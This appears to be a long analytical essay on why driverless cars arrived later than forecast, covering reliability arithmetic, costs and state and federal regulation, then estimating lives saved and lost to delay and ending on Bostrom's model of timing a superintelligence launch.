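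Heavy losses and falling share prices did not reliably predict which companies would survive. Aurora is still developing driverless trucks, though it looked like a failure to investors in 2022. In early 2024, The Week reported that Waymo and Cruise were thought to be scaling back their plans after huge losses. Cruise lost its funding that December, while Waymo now carries passengers in 14 cities.

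## What slowed deployment: technology, money or regulation?

Before 2020, self-driving cars were late mainly because their software could not handle enough rare situations to do without a human. From 2020 to 2023, the cost of solving that problem led several owners of self-driving companies to give up, and California's permits probably delayed Waymo in San Francisco by some months. Since 2024, the law has kept driverless taxis out of New York and a few other places, but the cars are still scarce even in states that have allowed them for years. Cautious regulation can therefore explain only a small part of the delay.

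### Rare situations

A self-driving car can handle almost every situation correctly and still fail often, because it meets so many of them. Suppose it meets ten situations a mile where it could make a mistake, such as a junction, a van parked in its lane or a child near the kerb. If it handles 99.9% of them correctly, it fails once in 1,000 situations, or once every 100 miles. A taxi that drives 170 miles a day, roughly the average for Waymo's cars in California, would fail nearly twice a day.

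The table shows the same calculation for other levels of reliability. A 10-mile demonstration contains 100 situations, so at 99.9% reliability the chance of getting through all of them is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%.

| Situations handled correctly | Average miles between failures | Chance of a faultless 10-mile demonstration | Failures per day among 4,000 taxis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 | 37% | 68,000 |
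| 99.9% | 100 | 90% | 6,800 |
| 99.99% | 1,000 | 99% | 680 |
| 99.999% | 10,000 | 99.9% | 68 |
| 99.9999% | 100,000 | 99.99% | 7 |

Most failures would do no harm, because the car might only stop for no reason or brake too hard. But if one failure in 100 led to a police-reportable crash, a car that handled 99.9% of situations would crash about 25 times as often as the human drivers in IIHS's study. To match them, it would have to handle about 99.996%.

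Demonstrations misled forecasters because a short ride reveals little about reliability. A journalist who takes one faultless 10-mile trip can't tell a car that fails every 100 miles from one that fails every 10,000. Demonstrations that allow repeated attempts reveal even less, because a taxi has to complete each trip on the first try. A car that fails once every 100 miles on average would finish one of the 100-mile routes Google first set itself only 37% of the time, but engineers who could keep trying would need only about 27 attempts on average to complete all ten routes.

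Test miles also reveal the common problems first. If there were 1,000 different rare problems, each occurring once in 100 million miles, together they would cause one failure every 100,000 miles. A company that tests for a million miles a year would see about ten failures a year and might think it had nearly finished. A fleet the size of Waymo's, which covers about 250 million miles a year, would see about 2,500.

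Driverless fleets still run into such problems. Claims Journal's *Amazon's Zoox Wins First US Approval for Paid Robotaxis Without Human Controls* (2026) lists flooded roads, construction zones and stopped school buses among the situations that have caused trouble. Zoox recalled its whole fleet of 105 vehicles in July 2026 because they might not detect heavy smoke. Waymo stopped using freeways for a time because of its problems with construction zones, so rare situations can still force a company to withdraw from parts of an operating area it has already opened.

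By 2019 developers were admitting that they had misjudged the difficulty. "We overestimated the arrival of autonomous vehicles," said Ford's chief executive, Jim Hackett, according to Autocar's *When will self-driving cars be a reality?* Jaguar Land Rover's head of engineering thought the industry could get "80% of the way there very, very quickly", but said that once the car was in charge, "the only answer is zero accidents". Ziv Binyamini, whose company Foretellix sells a way of checking test results, said that developers "don't know when they're done". By then, Argo's Bryan Salesky had narrowed Ford's plan for 2021 to a car that would not be for sale and would work only in one part of a city, at a limited speed.

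These admissions are fairly strong evidence, because it would have been more comfortable for the companies to tell shareholders that regulators were holding back finished cars, if that had been true. The remark about zero accidents also shows that some of the caution came from the manufacturers, since American regulators never set a standard that high.

### Early dates and running costs

Money helps to explain why the forecasts were so early, as well as why some cars never arrived. According to Autocar, Californian technology firms and consultants made carmakers afraid of missing out. Max Warburton, an analyst at Bernstein Research, wrote that executives had heard "day in and day out" that they were dinosaurs. Promising an early date was a way to answer that criticism. It could also attract investors and engineers, who had little reason to choose a company promising 2030 over one promising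 2020. GM gave its 2019 date directly to investors.

A shortage of money can't explain the dates missed before 2020. The industry spent about $100 billion from 2010 to 2021, and even the best-funded companies had no driverless service open to the public until October 2020. But by 2019, the high cost and uncertain return were pushing competitors, such as BMW and Daimler, to work together on the technology.

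Costs mattered more once the cars could drive alone, because removing the driver doesn't remove the other expenses. An ordinary ride-hailing company pays drivers for rides in their own cars, while a robotaxi company has to pay for its cars even when they are empty. Rogers (2026), in *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize*, estimates that charging, cleaning and maintenance may keep a third or more of a fleet off the road at any time.

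If a car and its sensors cost a hypothetical $150,000 and last five years, the company pays $82 a day for them. At 170 miles a day, with a passenger aboard for 52% of those miles, as in California last summer, the vehicle alone costs about 93 cents for each mile that someone rides. If passengers were aboard for 80% of the miles, it would cost 60 cents. The company must also pay for electricity, insurance, maps, depots and staff. Maps and depots are especially expensive per ride in a new city, where their cost is spread over only a few dozen cars.

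Remote assistance shows how unreliable software becomes a financial problem. Waymo's cars in California stop for help about once every 206 miles. If every car in a fleet of 4,000 did the same and each request took five minutes, the company would need about 275 hours of staff time a day, or 34 people on eight-hour shifts, plus spare staff for busy periods. If the cars needed help every five miles, it would need about 1,400 people. A company with less reliable software could put driverless cars on the road and still lose money on every ride.

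Technology and money are hard to separate as causes of delay after 2020. GM and Ford decided not to pay for the remaining work, but less work would have remained if the software had improved as quickly as they expected in 2016 and 2017.

### What federal law requires

American companies don't need federal approval before they sell a car. They certify for themselves that it meets federal equipment standards, and no federal standard yet covers how well software drives. Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, expects to finish the first such standard before President Trump's term ends. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that NHTSA plans to define the "behavioral competencies" a self-driving car needs and the tests to measure them.

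The equipment standards are a barrier only for unusual vehicles. They require a brake pedal and mirrors, for example, because regulators assumed a human would be driving. Waymo's cars have ordinary controls and comply. Zoox's vehicle has no steering wheel or pedals, so federal law delayed its paid service until July 2026, when the company got the exemption it needed to charge for rides. NHTSA is now proposing to drop the brake-pedal rule for cars that no human will drive.

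An exemption normally covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year. Ford's planned "high-volume" taxi without a steering wheel would soon have reached that limit, but Ford never had one ready to launch. The limit still leaves Zoox plenty of room, since the company could add almost 24 times as many vehicles in the first year as it had in July. The limit would be far too low for a company with Waymo's plans that wanted to leave out the steering wheel.

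Tesla is testing how firmly NHTSA will enforce its safety standards. In early September 2026, it launched the Cybercab, a taxi without a steering wheel, in six cities in Texas and Florida. Within days, NHTSA was investigating whether Tesla had broken those standards by skipping the exemption process, according to Techdirt.

Congress came close to loosening the limit in 2017, when the House passed a bill that would have allowed many more exemptions and stopped states from setting their own performance standards for self-driving cars. The Senate never voted on its version, and both bills lapsed at the end of 2018. This probably did little to slow deployment at the time, because no company was ready to use 2,500 exempt robotaxis and several states were already welcoming driverless cars.

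### Arizona and California

If regulation were the main obstacle, driverless services should have come much sooner in states with light rules. Arizona's governor told state agencies to support testing in 2015. In March 2018 he allowed cars with nobody in them, provided the company stated in writing that the cars could obey traffic law and stop safely if the software failed. California was stricter. It passed a law on self-driving cars in 2012, allowed testing with a safety driver in 2014, and created separate permits for driverless testing and for deployment in April 2018. A company that wants to charge passengers there also needs permission from the state's utilities commission.

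| | Arizona | California |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars allowed | March 2018 | April 2018, with permits |
| Waymo's driverless service open to everyone | October 2020, near Phoenix | 2024, in San Francisco |
| Waymo's fleet in late 2026 | More than 500 cars | More than 2,100 cars |

Waymo opened its driverless service to everyone in Arizona almost four years sooner than in California, though the two states began allowing driverless cars within about a month of each other. Even near Phoenix, where it needed hardly any further permission, Waymo took more than two and a half years to do so. It waited because it was still deciding when its cars were good enough, not because of the law.

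The extra years in San Francisco had several causes. Waymo chose to start on Phoenix's wide suburban streets, and its disengagement rate rose sharply when it moved much of its testing into San Francisco in 2021. Permits also added some time. In January 2023 the county's transportation authority asked the utilities commission to reject Waymo's request to run a commercial driverless service throughout the city, according to the California State Assembly. The commission approved the request that August, so Waymo waited at least seven months for permission. It then took until 2024 to open the service to everyone.

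The county objected, citing emergency calls about self-driving cars that drove erratically or stopped in traffic, sometimes for hours. Until April 2026, the state DMV could respond to such problems only by suspending or revoking a company's permit. Now it can instead limit a company's fleet size or restrict when, on which roads and in what weather its cars can drive, which may let it deal with a problem without closing a whole service.

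Arizona's lighter rules may have influenced where Waymo started, and Phoenix might also have waited longer if the state had been as strict as California. But permissive laws did not bring early services elsewhere. Texas legalised driverless cars in 2017 and barred its cities from adding their own rules, yet Waymo did not open to the public in Austin until 2025. California requires permits but has become the centre of the industry. Since 2021, companies have reported to NHTSA 1,352 crashes in California, 435 in Arizona and 237 in Texas, which is a rough guide to where the cars have been driving.

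California's new mileage requirements are also less demanding than they sound. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must now test cars for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can deploy them. Waymo drove about 50,000 miles a month in California in 2020. A company with five cars might need most of a year for each stage.

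Trucks are a better example of California's law slowing deployment. The state banned self-driving vehicles weighing more than 10,000 pounds until April 2026. The ban kept Aurora, which is based in Silicon Valley, from running its trucks on Californian roads, but the company still developed them. It had been testing them in Texas since 2025, according to *Driverless cars can now get citations* (Rodriguez, 2026). California now requires 500,000 miles of truck testing at each stage, but a company can do 400,000 of those miles in other states.

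### Where the law keeps driverless taxis out in 2026

New York is the clearest case of regulation slowing deployment. State law requires a human driver to keep a hand on the wheel at all times (Khalifeh, 2026, *Autonomous Tesla Cybercabs hit the streets of New York City*). Waymo's permit to test in New York City with a driver expired in March. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed letting places such as Buffalo and Albany opt into driverless trials, with each company paying a $1 million fee, but dropped the plan in February. No company has approval to run a driverless service anywhere in the state (Jefferson, 2026, *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars*).

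Safety was only part of the dispute. Jefferson attributes the defeat to labour unions, safety advocates and a drivers' group backed by Uber. *New York City has defeated Waymo* (Popa, 2026) blames the mayor, the taxi lobby and unions. The head of the city's taxi commission said she was concerned about both safety and the livelihoods of 180,000 drivers. In Massachusetts, after a union representing more than 70,000 drivers objected, the governor's office dropped a clause that would have legalised driverless taxis (Wilkins, 2026, *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*). It is reasonable to want to protect those jobs, but RAND modelled a different kind of delay, in which regulators wait for safer cars.

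Regulation may slow deployment in Washington, D.C. A bill published in November would cap each company at 200 vehicles and the city at 800. An earlier version would have let the transport department raise the cap, but now the council would have to pass another law. If a third of a company's cars were off the road, revenue from the other 133 or so would have to cover the costs of its maps, depots and staff. Rogers thinks paid service is unlikely before 2028, even if the council passes the bill this year.

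The Minneapolis city council voted to require a person in every self-driving car, but the mayor vetoed the ordinance. In October the council failed to override the veto, so the requirement is blocked for now, according to FOX 9's *Driverless rideshares* (2026). Driverless trucks face similar disputes. *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026) describes public wariness and even lawsuits.

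Congress could overrule some of these restrictions. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would limit what states and cities can regulate. It would be the first federal statute devoted to the safety of self-driving cars, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. A House subcommittee advanced it 12 to 11 in February. Debbie Dingell, its Democratic co-sponsor, withdrew her support and voted against it, though Smart Cities Dive reports that she still expected a bipartisan law eventually. A separate draft would raise the exemption limit from 2,500 vehicles a year to 90,000, according to AlgeriaTech's *A Decade of Failed Attempts Ends With H.R.7390*.

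Rules for trucks have more support. In May the House transportation committee voted 62–2 for a highway bill that would give the federal government two years to write a safety standard for driverless trucks. Manufacturers would have to show that a truck was at least as safe as one with a human driver. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) explains the details, although, despite the title, only the committee had passed the bill. Congress then put off the larger decision by extending the existing highway law to 11 December 2026 (Wilson, 2026, *What You Missed in the Transportation Reauthorization This Summer*).

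### How much should regulators be blamed?

Those who blame government disagree about which part of it is at fault, or who is influencing it. In *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*, the US Department of Transportation complains of red tape and "years of AV policy inaction" under President Biden. Briceno (2026), in *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*, reports that Bob Latta, the Republican sponsor of the SELF DRIVE Act, wants national standards to replace state restrictions. Carney (2026), in *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, argues that the biggest obstacle is the trial lawyer industry, which profits when people get hurt in crashes.

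The best example of regulation slowing deployment before 2020 comes from Europe. Audi offered Level 3 technology, which requires a person ready to take over, on its most expensive models from 2017, but European regulators had still not approved its use by 2019. Regulation therefore delayed a finished product, but this has little bearing on the robotaxis promised for American cities, which companies could have launched in Arizona as soon as they trusted the cars.

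The complaint about inaction under Biden fits Zoox better than the industry as a whole. From 2021 to 2024, Waymo expanded from Phoenix to San Francisco and Los Angeles without a change in federal law. California suspended Cruise only after a serious crash that the company disclosed badly, and Argo closed without having been suspended. Even counting the months Waymo spent waiting in San Francisco, regulators can't be responsible for most of the delay in those years either.

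The argument that regulation slowed deployment has become stronger since 2024, because Waymo now has a working service that it cannot offer in New York, Massachusetts or Washington, D.C. But those places together contain only about 8% of Americans. Bans also do not explain why Waymo has only about one car for every 10,000 residents in the Phoenix area, six years after opening to the public there.

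The Center for Auto Safety (2026), a consumer group, argues nearly the opposite of Duffy. It told Congress that without regulation, companies usually offer life-saving technology only to people who pay extra for it, and that the country already has ways to prevent many of its more than 100 road deaths a day. On this view, weak rules also lead to deaths, because a mandate can put a safety feature in every new car while a robotaxi fleet grows city by city. The group opposed the SELF DRIVE Act's "broad and unnecessary assertion of federal authority". Its argument for mandates applies best to features that are ready to install, such as automatic braking, and Congress could not have mandated driverless cars in 2018 because nobody had one to sell.

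Local bans also slow deployment less while the cars are scarce. If New York legalised driverless taxis tomorrow, Waymo would probably divert many of the first few hundred cars from Houston or Denver, so the ban changes where they drive more than how far they drive in total. Waymo spent about $1.1 million on lobbying in New York in the first half of 2026, while Uber and a group it backs spent more than $15 million there on a campaign about insurance costs. This suggests that New York was not a high priority for Waymo, though the company may have expected to lose. If Waymo reaches its target of 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, it will need more places to put them, and being shut out of the country's largest city will matter much more.

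## How many lives have driverless cars saved, and what did the delay cost?

Driverless cars have probably saved no more than about five lives in the United States so far. They have prevented many more injuries, including those in about 55 serious-injury crashes. The number of deaths caused by delay is harder to estimate. Taking today's fleet off the road for a year would lead directly to about two more deaths. If every later stage of adoption were also delayed by a year, the total would eventually reach about 26,000 additional deaths.

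### Lives saved so far

By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million driverless miles, about 0.008% of the distance Americans drive in a year. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) puts the national traffic death rate for 2024 at 1.20 per 100 million miles. At that rate, about three people would have died if humans had driven the same distance as Waymo's cars.

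The national rate is only a rough stand-in because it includes motorways and country roads as well as city streets, and Waymo advises against using it. Based on IIHS's figures for the places where Waymo drives, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes. This estimate counts every vehicle in a fatal crash, so a collision between two cars counts twice. It may still be the better starting point for a small fleet, because a Waymo that avoids a collision with a human driver prevents the whole crash rather than half of it.

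We then have to subtract the deaths in crashes involving Waymos. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes a fatal crash in September 2025, when a motorcyclist hit a Waymo from behind as it pulled into a parking lot. The impact threw the rider in front of another car, and the rider died in hospital. The Waymo may not have been at fault, but the comparison ignores fault for both Waymos and human drivers, so the death counts. Waymo's serious-injury category contains three crashes. The number of lives saved therefore ranges from zero, if all three crashes were fatal and human drivers would have had three deaths, to about five, if only the motorcyclist died and human drivers would have had six fatal crashes.

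The figure of 55 serious-injury crashes is firmer, because human drivers would have had about 58 and a few crashes more or less would not change the result much. But it assumes that every mile a Waymo drives replaces a mile a person would have driven. That is about right for a passenger who would otherwise have taken an Uber, since Uber drivers also drive without passengers between fares. It is too generous for a passenger who would have driven their own car. In California last summer, Waymo's cars carried a passenger for only 52% of their miles. The table shows the result if that share applies to the whole record and only the miles with a passenger replaced human driving.

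| Outcome | Avoided if all miles replaced human driving | Avoided if only miles with a passenger did |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 0 to 5 | −1 to 2 |
| Serious-injury crashes | 55 | 27 |
| Crashes with an airbag deployment | 357 | About 150 |
| All injury crashes | 841 | About 350 |

The minus sign means the cars could have added a death. Some passengers would otherwise have walked, taken a bus or stayed at home, which lowers the benefit further. Still, Waymo's injury rate is so low that injuries would rise overall only if its cars drove more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced.

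Other fleets change the total very little. Tesla's has driven only one million unsupervised miles. Baidu announced in February 2026 that its taxi service, Apollo Go, had passed 118 million driverless miles. At the American death rate, human drivers would have had one or two deaths over that distance. The Chinese government does not publish crash data, so outsiders can't tell whether Apollo Go has had more or fewer deaths than human drivers would have had.

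### The forecasts against the record

Waymo's fleet now covers about 250 million miles a year. At the 2025 national rate, human drivers covering that distance would be involved in crashes that kill nearly three people. If Waymo's cars reduce deaths as much as they reduce injuries, which nobody has yet shown, they save about two lives a year.

In 2013, the Eno Center for Transportation published three estimates by Fagnant and Kockelman of the lives self-driving cars could save. The lowest was 1,100 lives a year with 10% of cars self-driving, about 500 times the current figure. But that estimate assumed 12.7 million self-driving cars, more than 3,000 times as many as Waymo has, so anyone who expected the 10% scenario by 2025 was far too optimistic. Each Waymo therefore saves about six times as many lives as Fagnant and Kockelman expected from an early self-driving car. One reason is that a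 robotaxi drives around 60,000 miles a year, far more than a family car. Another is that Waymo's cars have about 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, while Fagnant and Kockelman assumed 50% fewer crashes for the first cars, which was too cautious.

Forecasters still make such estimates. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Innovation Highway Report* estimated that if a quarter of American vehicles were self-driving, there would be 5,000 to 12,000 fewer road deaths a year than in 2021, depending on how advanced the vehicles were. The top figure is more than a quarter of that year's 43,230 deaths (about 10,800), but it could be right if the cars also avoided many crashes that other drivers would have started. Even the bottom figure would require self-driving cars on a scale that no company has announced.

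In RAND's early-launch example, which Kalra and Groves meant as an illustration and not a forecast, driverless cars account for 80% of miles in 2060. If adoption had risen in a straight line towards that level, it would have reached 12% by 2026.

| RAND's early-launch example | Record by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Consumers can buy the cars in 2020 | The public could ride in them near Phoenix in 2020, but no company had one on sale by January 2026 |
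| 10% safer than human drivers at launch | IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes for Waymo in 2021–2024 |
| About 90% safer by 2035 | 82% fewer injury crashes for Waymo, on city streets with little snow |
| 80% of miles by 2060, or 12% by 2026 on a straight line | About 0.008% of miles |

On the straight-line version, the cars would have saved about 4,000 lives by 2026, which is probably too high because new products usually spread slowly at first. But even if the cars drove only 1% of miles in 2026 and were 42% safer (the straight-line estimate of their safety by now), they would save about 155 lives that year.

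RAND's date and pace of adoption did not match what happened. The idea that companies would launch cars barely safer than people also proved wrong, at least for Waymo, though Cruise may have launched cars that were worse. Waymo's injury record would have met RAND's 75% standard, so a rule set at that level might have delayed Waymo only slightly. But the evidence came from running the service, and a regulator would have needed it beforehand.

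Groves thought developers might find it extremely hard to make self-driving cars nearly perfect unless the cars were widely used. Waymo has come most of the way to that standard with a few thousand cars. This weakens one reason for selling imperfect cars to everyone, but it supports letting companies learn from a limited driverless service.

RAND's broader point about time holds up well. Waymo's cars are already about as safe as RAND hoped driverless cars would be in the early 2030s, but they save very few lives by national standards because there are so few of them.

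### The arithmetic of delay

Suppose that a delay of *D* years pushes back the whole path of adoption and safety, and that the cars then follow the same path as they would have done. In the long run:

lives lost to the delay ≈ *D* × lives saved per year at full adoption

A fleet that starts *D* years late still has to go through its first year, when it saves hardly anyone. By any distant date, it has missed the last *D* years of the original path, when the cars would have been saving the most lives. If full adoption means 80% of miles are driven in cars that are 90% safer, then at the 2025 level of deaths the yearly saving is 36,640 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 26,400 lives.

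The next table shows how many extra deaths a one-year delay would have caused by different dates. It uses the straight-line version of RAND's example, in which there would be 37,000 deaths a year without self-driving cars.

| Years after the original launch date | Extra deaths so far from starting one year late |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50 |
| 6 | 1,600 |
| 20 | 13,000 |
| 50 | 26,600 |

About half of the deaths come more than 20 years after the original launch date, and only about 6% come in the first six years. RAND's example of a 20-year delay results in 520,000 extra deaths, or 26,000 per year of delay, which is a similar figure. The two figures are close partly by luck, because RAND assumed faster adoption after a late launch, which reduces the number of extra deaths, and more driving, which increases it.

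Waymo (2026) estimated in June that its cars, driving more than four million miles a week, were preventing one serious-injury crash every eight days and about 13 injury crashes every week. If the fleet stopped for a year and then resumed as before, the direct effect would be about 45 more serious-injury crashes nationwide, nearly 700 more injury crashes of all kinds, and two more deaths.

People can therefore blame the same policy for almost no deaths or for thousands, depending on how much they assume it delayed. In 2023 Waymo waited at least seven months for California's permission to run a commercial driverless service throughout San Francisco. If it would otherwise have driven another five million miles there, those miles would have prevented about two serious-injury crashes and probably no deaths, at the rates it has recorded in the city since. But if the wait delayed the adoption of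 self-driving cars across the whole country by seven months, about 15,000 more people will eventually die as a result.

To choose between these figures, we need to know how likely the cars are to ever reach full adoption and what share of the delay lasts until then.

cost of delay ≈ direct loss + (chance of full adoption × share of the delay that lasts × *D* × yearly saving at full adoption)

A one-year pause would lead to about 1,300 lost lives if the chance of full adoption is 50% and 10% of the delay lasts. If only 1% of the delay lasts, the figure is about 130. A figure of 26,000 assumes that full adoption is certain and that the whole delay lasts.

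Both inputs are hard to estimate. On the chance of full adoption, the Eno Center for Transportation's *Shared Roadways Platforms and Benefits Integrating Autonomous Travel Choices* (2026) argues that robotaxis, human-driven taxis and privately owned cars have different costs and serve different needs. The center expects them to share the roads for the foreseeable future unless costs or technology change significantly. Driverless cars could still drive 80% of miles in 2060, but this outlook is more cautious than the center's 90% scenario from 2013 implied.

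How much of a delay lasts depends on what was limiting the company's growth. If Waymo were short of cars, it could keep building them during a pause and put them all on the road afterwards, so little of the delay would last. If the pause scared away investors, much more of it might last, although a competitor could fill part of the gap. The seven-month wait in San Francisco looks closer to the first case because Waymo has since expanded to 14 cities, but nobody can observe how large its fleet would be today without the wait.

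In a middle case, growth stops for a year. Suppose the cars would save two lives in 2027 and twice as many each year after that. By the end of 2031 they would have saved 62. With a one-year pause at the start, they would have saved 30, so 32 more people would have died. That is 16 times the two lives not saved in 2027, but only about 0.1% of 26,000.

Driverless cars may also save more lives per mile as they spread. Understanding AI read the reports of 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 72 of them, another road user ran into the Waymo, and in 48 of those a vehicle hit it from behind. A Waymo can do little to prevent those crashes, but many of them wouldn't happen if the other vehicle were a Waymo too. This supports Fagnant and Kockelman's assumption that nine times as many driverless cars would save more than nine times as many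 lives.

Any estimate of the harm caused by delaying self-driving cars should also count the harm that delay prevents. In San Francisco, Cruise's driverless cars crashed about four times as often as Uber's human drivers, though many of those crashes were minor. Keeping Cruise off the road may well have reduced injuries in the short run, while keeping Waymo off would have increased them. A single figure for "a year's delay to self-driving cars" obscures this difference between companies.

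### What other safety measures achieved

Americans have made almost no lasting progress on road deaths since 2010. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026) gives 0.99 deaths per 100 million miles for the first quarter of 2026, compared with 0.98 for the first quarter of 2010. The full-year rate was 1.10 in 2013, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities* (2025), then rose to 1.38 before returning to 1.10 in 2025.

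The recent fall in road deaths is nevertheless far larger than driverless cars could have produced. About 2,600 fewer people died in 2025 than in 2024, more than a thousand times the number of lives Waymo's cars save in a year. The National Safety Council, a non-profit group, credits states and cities that adopted the "Safe System" approach, which combines safer roads, speeds, vehicles and road users with better care after a crash, according to Claims Journal's *Traffic Fatalities Down in First Half of 2025* (2025). That explanation may be partly right, but deaths had jumped during the pandemic, so some of the fall is probably a return to normal.

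The United States had 3.35 road deaths per 100 million miles in 1976, according to Scanlon and colleagues. At that rate, about 110,000 Americans would have died on the roads in 2024, instead of just over 39,000. Safer vehicles explain part of the difference. NHTSA estimates that frontal airbags saved 50,457 lives between 1975 and 2017, an average of nearly 1,200 a year. That is slightly more than Fagnant and Kockelman expected 12.7 million self-driving cars to save each year.

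Airbags are also a real example of RAND's argument. Engineers proposed them in the 1950s, and General Motors first offered them to the public in the early 1970s. Early designs endangered some occupants, and by the start of 2009 researchers had attributed 320 deaths to airbags going off. Manufacturers improved the designs while the airbags were in use, and the lives saved far outnumbered the deaths. Scanlon and colleagues, who all work for Waymo, use this history to argue that wider agreement about the safety of driverless cars could speed up their adoption. But the comparison is limited, because manufacturers could fit an airbag to any new car and it would work on every road, whereas a robotaxi company has to prepare each city.

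Automatic emergency braking has the same advantage as airbags. Waymo says automatic braking roughly halves the crashes in which a car runs into the vehicle ahead, and that those make up about a quarter of all crashes. A car with the feature would have about one-eighth fewer crashes, a small benefit next to Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes. But if cars with automatic braking drove 1% of American miles, they would prevent roughly 20 times as many crashes as Waymo's whole fleet does. The gap in deaths would be smaller, since rear-end crashes are less often fatal than many other kinds.

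Other countries cut road deaths substantially without driverless cars. In the European Union, they fell from about 30,000 in 2010 to about 20,000 in 2023. In Norway, they fell from just over 200 in 2010 to fewer than 100 in 2020. If the United States had cut its deaths by 30% from their 2014 level, about 23,000 people would have died in 2025 instead of 36,640. That is nearly 14,000 fewer deaths in one year, a larger reduction than Fagnant and Kockelman expected if half of all cars were self-driving. Americans drive more than Europeans and often live in places built around fast, wide roads, so they could not have copied those results quickly. But the methods were already available in 2010, before driverless taxis existed.

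Waymo argues that the country does not have to choose between self-driving cars and other safety measures, because private investors pay for its cars and safer streets would help its passengers too. Waymo is right about the money, but each approach reduces the number of lives the other can save. If other measures cut road deaths by 30%, self-driving cars at full adoption would save about 18,500 lives a year instead of 26,400, and the number of lives lost to each year of delay would fall by the same amount.

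## How does the argument that delaying AI costs lives hold up against this record?

The argument holds up well when a law keeps a working product off the market. It is much weaker when nobody has built the product yet, because the people who promised self-driving cars predicted how safe the cars would be far more accurately than when they would arrive or how many there would be. Many of the largest claims about lives AI could save concern products that don't exist yet.

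### The argument for cars

In July 2016 Rosekind, then head of NHTSA, centered a speech on the 35,200 deaths on American roads the year before and the 94% of crashes that his agency tied to human choice or error. If technology could account for all those errors, he said, it could "potentially prevent or mitigate 19 of every 20 crashes" (NHTSA's *Remarks* (2016)). By December the agency was describing cars that might "eliminate traffic fatalities altogether", according to the transcript of NHTSA's *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy Public Meeting* (2016).

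In the July speech where Rosekind asked about the lives lost while waiting for perfect cars, he also said that cars only as safe as human drivers would not be good enough. A month earlier he had told a conference, "We need to start with two times better" (Bloomberg, 2016). RAND later quoted his question to support selling cars that were just better than human drivers, a much lower standard than he wanted.

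Musk made the moral charge more directly in Tesla's *Master Plan, Part Deux*, published in July 2016. He wrote that Tesla's driver assistance, when used correctly, was already significantly safer than a person driving alone, and that it would be "morally reprehensible" to hold it back merely to avoid bad publicity. That October, according to AP's *Tesla CEO*, he told journalists that if a negative article put people off using autonomous vehicles, "you're killing people". He contrasted the few crashes involving Tesla's system with the 1.2 million people who die on the world's roads each year.

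The comparison mixes two products. Tesla was selling a Level 2 assistant, but preventing most of the 1.2 million deaths would take driverless cars all over the world. Musk expected regulators worldwide to want about six billion miles of experience before approving those. Tesla's fleet was gathering just over three million miles a day, so at that rate it would have needed more than five years to reach that total, although he presumably expected the fleet to grow.

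Doctors now make the argument with better evidence. In a 2025 interview with New Hampshire Public Radio, the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin compared the more than 100 American road deaths each day to the loss of a full plane. In a New York Times essay, which Schneier quotes in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Slotkin likened Waymo's results to those of a medical trial that researchers stop early because the treatment works too well to withhold.

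In May 2026 Slotkin and the cardiologist Eric Topol organised an open letter, initially signed by 18 other clinicians. The signatories ask state and local governments to replace "unwarranted regulatory barriers" and criticise efforts to block robotaxis in New York, Massachusetts, Washington state, Minnesota and Washington, D.C. Axios' *Doctors rally behind autonomous vehicles as public health issue* (2026) reports that the letter relies on a study by Waymo employees, which found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles. Slotkin says neither he nor Topol is paid for this work or has a financial interest in a self-driving company.

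The comparison with a medical trial is only partly right. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* calls the human driver "the control group", but nobody randomly assigned trips to Waymo or human drivers, as researchers would in a trial. IIHS's similar result partly offsets this weakness. A successful trial also supports only the drug tested, so Waymo's record is no reason to approve another company's cars. The letter partly acknowledges this by calling on the federal government to collect comparable data from every company. Hospital researchers in Toronto who analysed Waymo's data saw "tremendous potential" to prevent injuries, but said the cars would need "appropriate regulation and oversight" (University of Toronto's *Will self-driving cars slash traffic injuries?*).

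### The argument for AI

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the same charge about AI as a whole in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) quotes his claim that AI can save lives "if we let it". Fortune (2023) quotes his stronger claim that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that allowing deaths which AI could have prevented is "a form of murder". TechSpot's *Marc Andreessen publishes manifesto* reports that he thinks AI can fix several causes of death, including car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire.

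Andreessen gives no date and no number of lives, so nobody can score his claim as a forecast. But he says that any delay costs lives, so a single counterexample would refute him. Keeping Cruise's cars off the road probably reduced injuries in the short run, because they crashed more often than human ride-hail drivers.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom quantifies the argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He asks when people alive today should want someone to launch an AI powerful enough to cure diseases and reverse ageing. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. He compares humanity to a heart patient deciding whether to have a risky operation, because refusing is also dangerous.

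His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average. After a successful launch they would have 1,400 years, because everyone would face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If the launch has a chance *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

*x* < 97%

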